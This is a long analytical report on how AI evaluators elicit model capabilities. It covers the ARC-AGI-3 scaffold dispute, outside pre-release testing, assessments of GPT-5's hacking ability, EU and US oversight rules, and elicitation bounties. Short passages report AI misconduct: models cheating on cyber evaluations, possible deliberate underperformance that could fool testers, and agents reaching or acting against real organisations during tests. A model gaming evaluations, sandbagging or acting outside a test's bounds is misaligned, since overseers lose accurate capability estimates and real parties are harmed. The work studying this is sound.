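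If a team fails an easy control, its failures on real models deserve little weight. Passing a control shows only that the team can find that kind of hidden capability, so organisers would learn more from several controls that hide different capabilities in different ways than from many similar ones.

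## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute between a developer and an independent tester

Without a control of this kind, a tester may learn of a large shortfall only when someone who knows the model better disputes the score. OpenAI disputed a score in July 2026, after finding that the official scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, discarded its model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize kept its original test and added a second one. In September the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the original test and 99.9% on the new one.

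### Games without instructions

The benchmark's founding paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, in which the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

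The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the AI completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, it earns

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, unfinished levels earn nothing, and no game can score above 100%. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions.

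ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models over the internet and another 55 fully private ones for its prize contest.

The official leaderboard originally used the same minimal scaffold for every model. Each model got no tools, only a short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should try to win. The scaffold passed the model's visible reply on to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes. ARC Prize wanted to measure models' general ability, not engineers' skill at preparing them for these games. The top score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

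ARC Prize had some evidence for this rule. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. With one scaffold, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with such scaffolds doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the 97.1% score is evidence of a severe elicitation shortfall, because the model could play almost as efficiently as people in a game where it scored 0% with the official set-up. The game it played well isn't among the three that ARC Prize says the researchers targeted, so the scaffold may have carried over better than ARC Prize concluded.

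A cost-saving rule could also lower scores. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on the second level also loses the chance to do better on later levels, which are worth more.

### Which games the "tripled" score covers

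In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and attributed the low scores to the models' reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 as the model that has the right idea but can't turn it into a plan. In one game, it noticed that objects were mirrored but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. Its guesses included Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

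On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Prompted by ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI's staff read through Sol's attempts and described their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

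OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the record gets too long. Both are standard in OpenAI's own products. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning is likely to reopen questions it has already settled, so the original scaffold may have caused some of the problems ARC Prize had diagnosed in GPT-5.5.

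| GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official | public | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, context compacted | public | 38.3% |

The "tripled" in OpenAI's title refers to the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The better-known 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% makes the gain look nearly fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, but those scores also come from different sets of games and different scaffolds. If the new settings had also tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's.

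Sol produced only about a sixth as many output tokens with the new settings, so its gain on the public games did not come from a bigger token budget. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. This is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game, because that requires only two people to succeed at each game. By OpenAI's estimate, Sol was much closer to the average tester than its official score suggested.

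### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize first answered that it used one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and devised the benchmark, then accepted general settings that any customer can use, but ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder read this as a concession. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but he considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

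The Decoder adds that the disagreement was partly about whether ARC Prize had been using an older type of connection to OpenAI's models, without features that the connection to Anthropic's models already offered. If so, ARC Prize had not tested the two companies' models on equal terms, even though it used the same scaffold for both.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize applied the change in September, when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The scores and costs are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

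| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

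The Provider Adapter scored higher than the standard scaffold and cost less at every effort level, so a bigger budget can't explain the gain, as it could in the Mathematical Olympiad case. At low effort, the standard scaffold scored 80 points lower. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the benchmark's levels.

Under the standard scaffold, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to reason in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. Chance could also have contributed, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's current testing policy.

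The semi-private games pass through the developers' servers, so some leakage is possible even though the developers have agreed not to retain the games. But leakage would not easily explain the gap, since both scaffolds used the same games.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. Many readers then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize has now committed to labeling the scaffold for each result, but its *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without scaffold labels.

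By December, several models had nearly perfect scores with their providers' features switched on. The table combines the September figures with the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from the unlabelled list and is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
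| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The standard scaffold lowers some models' scores by nearly three times as many points as others', so its ranking partly reflects how much losing private reasoning hurts each model's performance. The Provider Adapter scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models.

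### Perfect scores on the public games

Outside teams had already scored far higher than the official results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three agents from July 2026 with scores of 99% or more: baseline1, Retrodict, and Tycho, which reached 100%. Baseline1 and Tycho can write a working model of the game as a program and use it to plan. Before using another move on a theory about the rules, Retrodict checks the theory against everything it has already seen.

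Spending more did not reliably produce a higher score. Baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400, while an earlier agent called DreamTeam scored 38.1% for $18,000. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, scored only 5.2%. These entries are months apart and may have used different models, so the leaderboard can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from elicitation.

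All of these scores are on the 25 public games, where success is weaker evidence because anyone can study the games and build what they learn into a scaffold, deliberately or not. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves, which requires no ability from a model. The leaderboard's rules require general-purpose systems, but entrants report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores and ARC Prize doesn't normally check them. An entrant could also run an agent several times and submit the best result.

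There is also no reliable way to convert a public score into a hidden one. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, which fits Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. But ARC Prize now states in its policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

Most outside teams can test only on the public games. *Schema* (2026) explains that its experiments use them because ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use. TNW reports that a scaffold from Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 30.2% is from hidden games and Nvidia's result is probably from public ones, and because clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently.

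Still, tuning alone doesn't explain the near-perfect public scores. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) treats the public games as saturated by well-designed scaffolds, and GPT-6 Astra later did as well on hidden games without a scaffold built for them. Purpose-built systems can also succeed on games their makers haven't seen. Tufa Labs won the first milestone of the prize contest and then the final, for which ARC Prize reported a score of 72.56%. That result is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's claim in April that engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games, but it doesn't answer ARC Prize's other objection, that skill built for these games may be useless for anything else.

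### Fair comparison and full capability

ARC Prize has a good case for keeping the standard scaffold. Its human testers had no tools or coaching, and it wants to know which models can also manage without them. The scaffold lets a model keep notes, so a model that fails to write down what it will need has a real weakness. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, and it believes that a future system of this kind should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

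The comparison with people is not fully equal. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, humans and AI get the same information about the game, but only the humans can remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the standard scaffold, which discards it, tests them in a condition that few customers would choose.

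Both organisations are right about the question they are asking. The standard scores suit comparisons of models under one minimal interface, and the 99.9% is the best lower bound on what Astra can do. Elicitation should be judged only against what a model can do, and by that measure the standard scaffold was inadequate for every model in the December table. If these games had tested for a dangerous capability, and scores above 80% had required extra safeguards, Astra would have been judged safe on the official test but would have exceeded the threshold with settings that any developer can switch on.

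The correction also depended on OpenAI wanting a higher score. Its model had looked weak on the benchmark, a rival had a better result, and OpenAI's post recommends its API (the interface developers use to access its models) to readers. OpenAI also knew how it had trained the model to handle long tasks, which an outside tester might not. On a test of weapons knowledge, a developer would have the same inside knowledge but much less reason to look for a fault in the scaffold. Such faults may be fairly common, since OpenAI had previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning.

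## Outside testers before a model's release

It may take an outsider to notice that a developer's score on a test of a dangerous capability is too low. Several developers now let government institutes and private evaluators test a new model in the weeks before release. The findings usually appear alongside the developer's own in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In principle, readers then have results from two attempts to elicit the same model's capabilities. How much the second attempt adds depends on the access and resources the outsiders had.

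### What testers get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the output. The output may include the model's raw reasoning, and the model may be a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal activity and use any training method.

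Each kind of access removes a particular cause of low scores. A helpful-only model keeps testers from mistaking a refusal for inability. Visible reasoning helps them see whether the model misunderstood a task, held back or couldn't do it. Token probabilities reveal rare successes. If a model answers a question correctly 3% of the time, a tester who samples 20 answers has a 54% chance of seeing only wrong ones, but if the answer is short, the tester could read the 3% directly from the token probabilities. Fine-tuning can recover a skill that prompts miss, as it did with password-locked models.

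In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked developers for a helpful-only version of the model, a way to turn safeguards off, and fine-tuning access. It also wanted regular discussions about elicitation techniques and internal results with the staff who knew the model best.

Developers gave less than this in 2025. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies heavily on the companies' own survey answers. The time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from Charnock and colleagues.

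| Model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nine named, including METR and the UK and US institutes | helpful-only model, filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | testers, after company review of pre-release work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, Apollo Research | pre-release snapshot | a week or less | testers, after company review |
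| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unnamed | ordinary model, filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | company staff write the reports |
| Grok-4 | unnamed | helpful-only model | over 5 weeks | testers, after company review |
| GLM-4.6 | a Chinese government academy | helpful-only model | not given | testers, without approval, after release |

None of these entries mentions fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of any outside testing for Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

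The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't build a scaffold for the model, adapt their methods or repeat failed tests. To save time, the AI Security Institute designs and reviews its tests, and even drafts the report, before the model arrives, and finalizes only the prompts and settings afterwards. This leaves little room for the improvisation that produced the largest gains in the re-runs of published tests.

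The model can also change while outsiders are testing it. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, though it called the definition of "similar" an open question. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute found a problem, and according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute then couldn't properly test the final configuration. A late round of training could make an outside capability score out of date in the same way.

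Outside testers mostly choose their own tasks and methods, but the developer influences what they study by deciding whom to invite. Both named testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined misalignment, such as deception and self-preservation, so the Future of Life Institute's table lists no outside capability result to compare with Anthropic's.

### How to read two scores

Suppose a developer reports 40% on a hacking test and an outsider gets 55%. If they used the same model, tasks and budget, and the gap is larger than run-to-run noise, the developer's result was at least 15 points below what the model could score. But the outsider should first check how the model earned the extra points, because a model can raise its score by exploiting a loophole without showing the skill being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

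If the outsider gets 25% instead, it probably had less time, shallower access or a scaffold that suited older models. The developer hasn't necessarily exaggerated, and its 40% is still the better lower bound. The gap gives a rough idea of how far a tester with that much time and access falls short, which can help readers interpret an outside score when it is the only one available.

Equal scores make it less likely that either team made a large mistake of its own, but both may have missed the same things. The AI Security Institute wrote its tests with Inspect, free software it released for the whole field. If a developer uses Inspect too, an unsuitable default setting could lower both scores equally. The institute also asked for an exchange of elicitation advice, which should raise the outsider's score but makes the second effort less independent of the first. A model that deliberately underperformed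 could also fool both teams.

These readings assume that the two teams ran the same tasks, which they seldom do. Say each team gives the model one attempt at 50 tasks and it succeeds on about half. If the teams use different tasks of equal average difficulty, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

or 10 points. A gap of less than about 20 points could then easily be due to chance. In practice, nobody knows whether two sets of tasks are equally hard, so even a larger gap may have nothing to do with elicitation.

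Testers may not see the developer's internal results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation rules out a glaring conflict but doesn't show which team got better performance from the model, or by how much.

### GPT-5 and hacking

Several teams published assessments of GPT-5's hacking ability in 2025 and reached different conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* compares gpt-5-thinking mainly with o3, its predecessor. On capture-the-flag challenges, the new model did about as well as o3 or slightly worse. It solved none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help, including the easy ones. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk.

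About a week after the launch, the security company XBOW published a much more dramatic account, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). It attributes GPT-5's performance to the company's own platform, which gives a model purpose-built tools and runs specialised agents side by side under a central coordinator. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The platform had previously used a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models.

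| XBOW's measure | Earlier models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's finds made in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps to produce a working attack | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms on file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

The agent also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time, which is presumably the "doubling" in the title. On the benchmark, successes rose by about 44% and failures fell by more than half.

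De Moor and Ziegler present these numbers as evidence that the platform brought out ability that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the numbers compare different models on one platform. To measure what the platform adds, XBOW would also need to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark in a plain scaffold, and it reports no such run. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini mixture and says only that o3 had never been much use in its system. GPT-5 could match o3 in OpenAI's scaffold and still easily beat the older mixture in XBOW's, so both companies' results could be correct.

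The two companies' tests therefore differed in tasks, scaffold and baseline. XBOW doesn't specify its GPT-5 variant, reasoning setting or budgets. Running both o3 and GPT-5 in both scaffolds on one set of tasks would have settled most of the question. Still, XBOW's results suggest that a reader of the system card would probably have underestimated how well GPT-5 could perform in a specialised system. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

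XBOW's result is a lower bound too. In a single run, GPT-5 missed 30% of the flaws that the earlier models had found, so the two set-ups together found more than either alone.

A third assessment came from Irregular, a private tester listed in the Future of Life Institute's table under its former name, Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at planning and carrying out multi-step attacks, but not yet dependable. It sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to pursue it. A coordinating program that follows up every promising lead might fix some of these failures, which would help explain why Irregular was less impressed than XBOW.

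Palisade's researchers, who had no hacking product to sell, entered GPT-5 in elite hacking contests (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. This rank has the weaknesses of any contest rank, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was better than o3, but it supports XBOW's view that the model was already a strong hacker in the right set-up.

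XBOW, Irregular and Palisade all assessed GPT-5's hacking ability more favourably than OpenAI did in its comparison with o3, but none of them re-ran OpenAI's tests. It is still unknown whether OpenAI under-elicited the model and, if so, by how much.

XBOW's report also came too late to affect the release. In 2026, OpenAI gave the company access to GPT-5.5 a couple of weeks before launch, according to *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026). This allowed XBOW to test the model with a well-developed outside scaffold before release, but XBOW isn't a disinterested tester because it also sells the resulting product.

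### Government institutes and a rival developer

The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results in November and December 2024. These tests set the precedent for later government testing, but they didn't repeat the developers' evaluations. The UK institute uses tests it has prepared in advance, so its scores come from different tasks than a developer's and can't be compared directly.

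The most prominent recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to the model. The UK institute then tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. Riegler and colleagues treat this as corroboration of Anthropic's claim. The result supports the general claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but finding unknown flaws in real software is a different task from working through a simulated network, so it can't show whether Anthropic had elicited everything it could.

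A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos and noted that it did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. One outside tester had run both developers' models on the same task, a comparison that the developers' own system cards can't provide. But with only ten runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for Mythos and 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one would take roughly 290 runs of each model.

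The risk is also higher if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance. Success rates also depend on the tester's budget. In mid-2026 the UK institute found that raising its limits on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

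A rival developer might be the best-equipped outside tester, since it has expert staff, plenty of computing power and a motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. According to OpenAI's post on the exchange, each company ran its internal safety and misalignment evaluations on models the other had already released. The tests therefore mostly concerned how the models tend to behave, and neither company was trying to get the highest possible score on a dangerous task. Because the exchange came after release and used each company's own tests, it can't show whether either had under-elicited its model's capabilities. Rivals could adapt the arrangement to check for this if they were willing to let each other's engineers work on unreleased models.

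Governments have also tested agents together. A joint exercise in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and aimed to improve methods for testing agents. Common methods make results from different countries easier to compare, but they also make the testers more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the model has little capability left to elicit. When two institutes agree on a set-up and publish one joint score, readers also can't see how much separate results would have differed.

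### The case for independent funding

Developers choose their outside testers and sometimes pay them. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its testers, and its own staff rate the severity of the testers' findings and write the reports. A tester that depends on a developer for income and future access has some reason to avoid results that would embarrass the developer. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* extends this worry to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main point of contact. The article calls for research capacity fully outside the industry.

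Independent funders could pay for weeks of work on raising a model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities, which is the work a developer has least reason to fund. But a small grant might do more harm than good. In early 2026, the UK institute and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking. An outside tester without such a budget will probably report a low score, which then appears to confirm the developer's low score.

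Opponents object to the cost of outside testing, and specialists in elicitation are scarce. But only about five companies develop the most advanced models, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with so few, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, that a leaked record of successful attacks would help real attackers, and that a tester who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. They think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers access through a controlled interface and using confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. That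 seems plausible for trade secrets.

The risk that the tests themselves cause harm is harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left test systems connected to the internet. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but evaluators do many runs. The UK institute has also disclosed that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test. Adding more outside testers means more places where such a mistake can happen, so the budget has to include secure test facilities.

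Longer tests also delay the product and take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise them. Under one proposed US framework, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would then be only as effective as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. The deadline would also give a developer little reason to help a slow evaluator finish.

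Finally, developers know their own models better than outsiders do, which is mainly a reason to share that knowledge. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, for example, OpenAI recognised that its model needed its earlier reasoning. To keep some independence, the outside team could first record a score working alone, then try again with the developer's scaffold and advice. The first score would show what the team had found independently, and the difference between the two would show how much the developer's help added.

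A well-funded independent institute that can only send prompts to the finished product will still miss capabilities that appear after fine-tuning. Government testing also doesn't guarantee that results will be public. In August 2026 the White House kept its framework for evaluating models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasons for any outcome. Outsiders would need at least the methods and budgets to judge whether the government's elicitation was better than the developer's.

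### What the European code and the US accord require

The European code comes close to requiring a second elicitation effort. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", in addition to the developers' own evaluations. That appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation and entitles outside evaluators to adequate access, information, time and computing power. On a natural reading, the outside evaluators must therefore make a serious attempt of their own to bring out the model's capabilities, not just check the developer's paperwork.

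The appendix doesn't require the outside tester to repeat the developer's tasks or use a different scaffold, so a developer could comply even if nobody can compare its results with the tester's.

A developer may also go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. But poor elicitation would lower those scores, so a developer that under-elicits its model could avoid the outside evaluation that might have revealed the mistake. The other conditions, which include a safety margin and no known differences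 that would materially raise the risk, reduce this danger but don't eliminate it.

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the code's chairs that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The Act's obligations are binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's availability if necessary. It could therefore arrange its own elicitation effort when it doubts a developer's results.

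The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires much less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee. The outside evaluator might test the model as part of that assessment, but the accord doesn't require a second attempt to elicit the model's capabilities.

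The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

US government testing is separate from the accord. In May 2026 the government announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump later signed an executive order that provides for a 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the European figure. The draft's 90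 days would have given testers about three times as long to build scaffolds, repeat failed tests and fine-tune the model.

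## Who enters contests and bounties, and what the prize buys

A government or research group that wants more teams to test a model can offer a prize, called an elicitation bounty, and let teams choose whether to enter. The organiser pays only for success, so a bounty may be a cheap way to buy expert work. The evidence on who enters is thin, but it suggests that the prize covers only a small part of the cost of the work and that some strong teams stay away.

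### Who came for $7,500

Palisade invited 14 organisations to enter AI teams in its first hacking contest, AI vs. Humans, and two accepted. Petrov and Volkov list the responses by type of team.

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came unasked | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups building AI hacking tools | 9 | 0 | 1 | CAI |
| Research groups | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cyagent |
| Frontier laboratories | 2 | 1 | 0 | FCT |
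| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 | Imperturbable, Project S1ngularity |

Most of the start-ups didn't reply, though Petrov and Volkov had expected them to be keen, since a company could advertise that its agent had beaten most of the humans. Petrov and Volkov guess that they either serve a few specific customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or already have other credentials, such as a high rank in bug bounty programmes. A bad public result would also hurt a company more than a hobbyist, and bad results are easy to get, as Palisade found with its own agents in Cyber Apocalypse.

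The start-ups' absence matters because any forecast of what more teams would add depends on the entrants being a fair sample of all teams. If the best-equipped teams stay away, the top score may be well below what some team already achieves in private. That gap was small in this contest, where four agents solved all but one of the challenges, but it could have been large in a harder one. Few teams returned for Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI was the only outside team to accept Palisade's invitation.

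### What the money could have paid for

If CAI had won the whole prize pool, its developers would have earned about $15 an hour for roughly 500 hours of work, before model fees. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that work would cost $25,000, more than three times the pool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered outside developers £100 to £200 an hour for successful work. At those rates, the same hours would cost £50,000 to £100,000, roughly 9 to 17 times the pool, which was worth about £5,800 at the time.

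So the prize can't explain the effort. CAI's makers were building a product their company sells, and the contest gave them a public result to point to. The prize could plausibly have paid for Imperturbable's 17 hours, which come to $850 at the same assumed wage. For the other entrants, it was mostly an incentive to enter systems they had built for other reasons.

Petrov and Volkov stress that AI agents nearly completed the contest for a prize pool of only $7,500, but the elicitation itself cost far more than the organiser paid. They propose that public agencies fund prizes for AI entrants at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held each year, and think such contests may eventually need little or no funding. They also recommend open contests to AI developers as a quick check on internal tests. Open contests could be good value for hacking, because companies already have commercial reasons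 to build hacking agents. For a capability that nobody sells, a bounty would have to cover most of the development cost, and $7,500 would buy about a month of one person's time at $50 an hour.

Palisade got a much larger response when entering took less work. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade's 2025 bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals drew 295 submissions in five weeks, for prizes totalling $3,750. An entry consisted of a prompt, a description and a packaged test environment. The bounty rewarded striking misbehaviour instead of high scores, so it is weak evidence of what elicitation costs. But it does show that easy entry moves the work to the organiser. To find nine winners, Palisade ran the submissions with its own agent, had a model screen the records and then had people judge them. A hacking contest avoids most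 of this work because software can check a flag.

### The UK bounty for scaffolds

In November 2024 AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, opened a bounty for new tests of autonomous abilities, such as whether a system could copy itself across the internet. Through the same bounty, it wanted to buy or license the best available scaffolds for planning, carrying out tasks and coding, in a form that would run in its Inspect software.

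A contest score applies to one model on one set of tasks, but an institute that buys the scaffold can run it on the next model, before release, on tests it keeps secret. The scaffold will go out of date as models change, so the institute would have to keep updating it or buying new ones.

AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, and more for exceptional work. It set out separate terms for scaffolds. At AISI's hourly rates, the range for tests would pay for 15 to 150 hours of work, so it would not have covered a scaffold like CAI's. Applicants first submitted a design or proposal, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who went on to build a test received regular feedback and £2,000 for computing.

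AISI received more interest than it expected and extended the first deadline by two weeks. Some of the interest came from beginners. The blog post *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) describes finding the bounty two days before the deadline, with little experience of Inspect, and choosing to design a test because that seemed more achievable in the time. We can't tell from one blog post who else applied, but building a competitive scaffold is probably harder than designing a test, so a bounty for both may receive mostly tests.

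AISI doesn't appear to have published how many scaffolds it acquired, what it paid, or whether any of them raised a model's score. Those results would be useful because the bounty is the closest thing to a direct trial of buying elicitation from the public.

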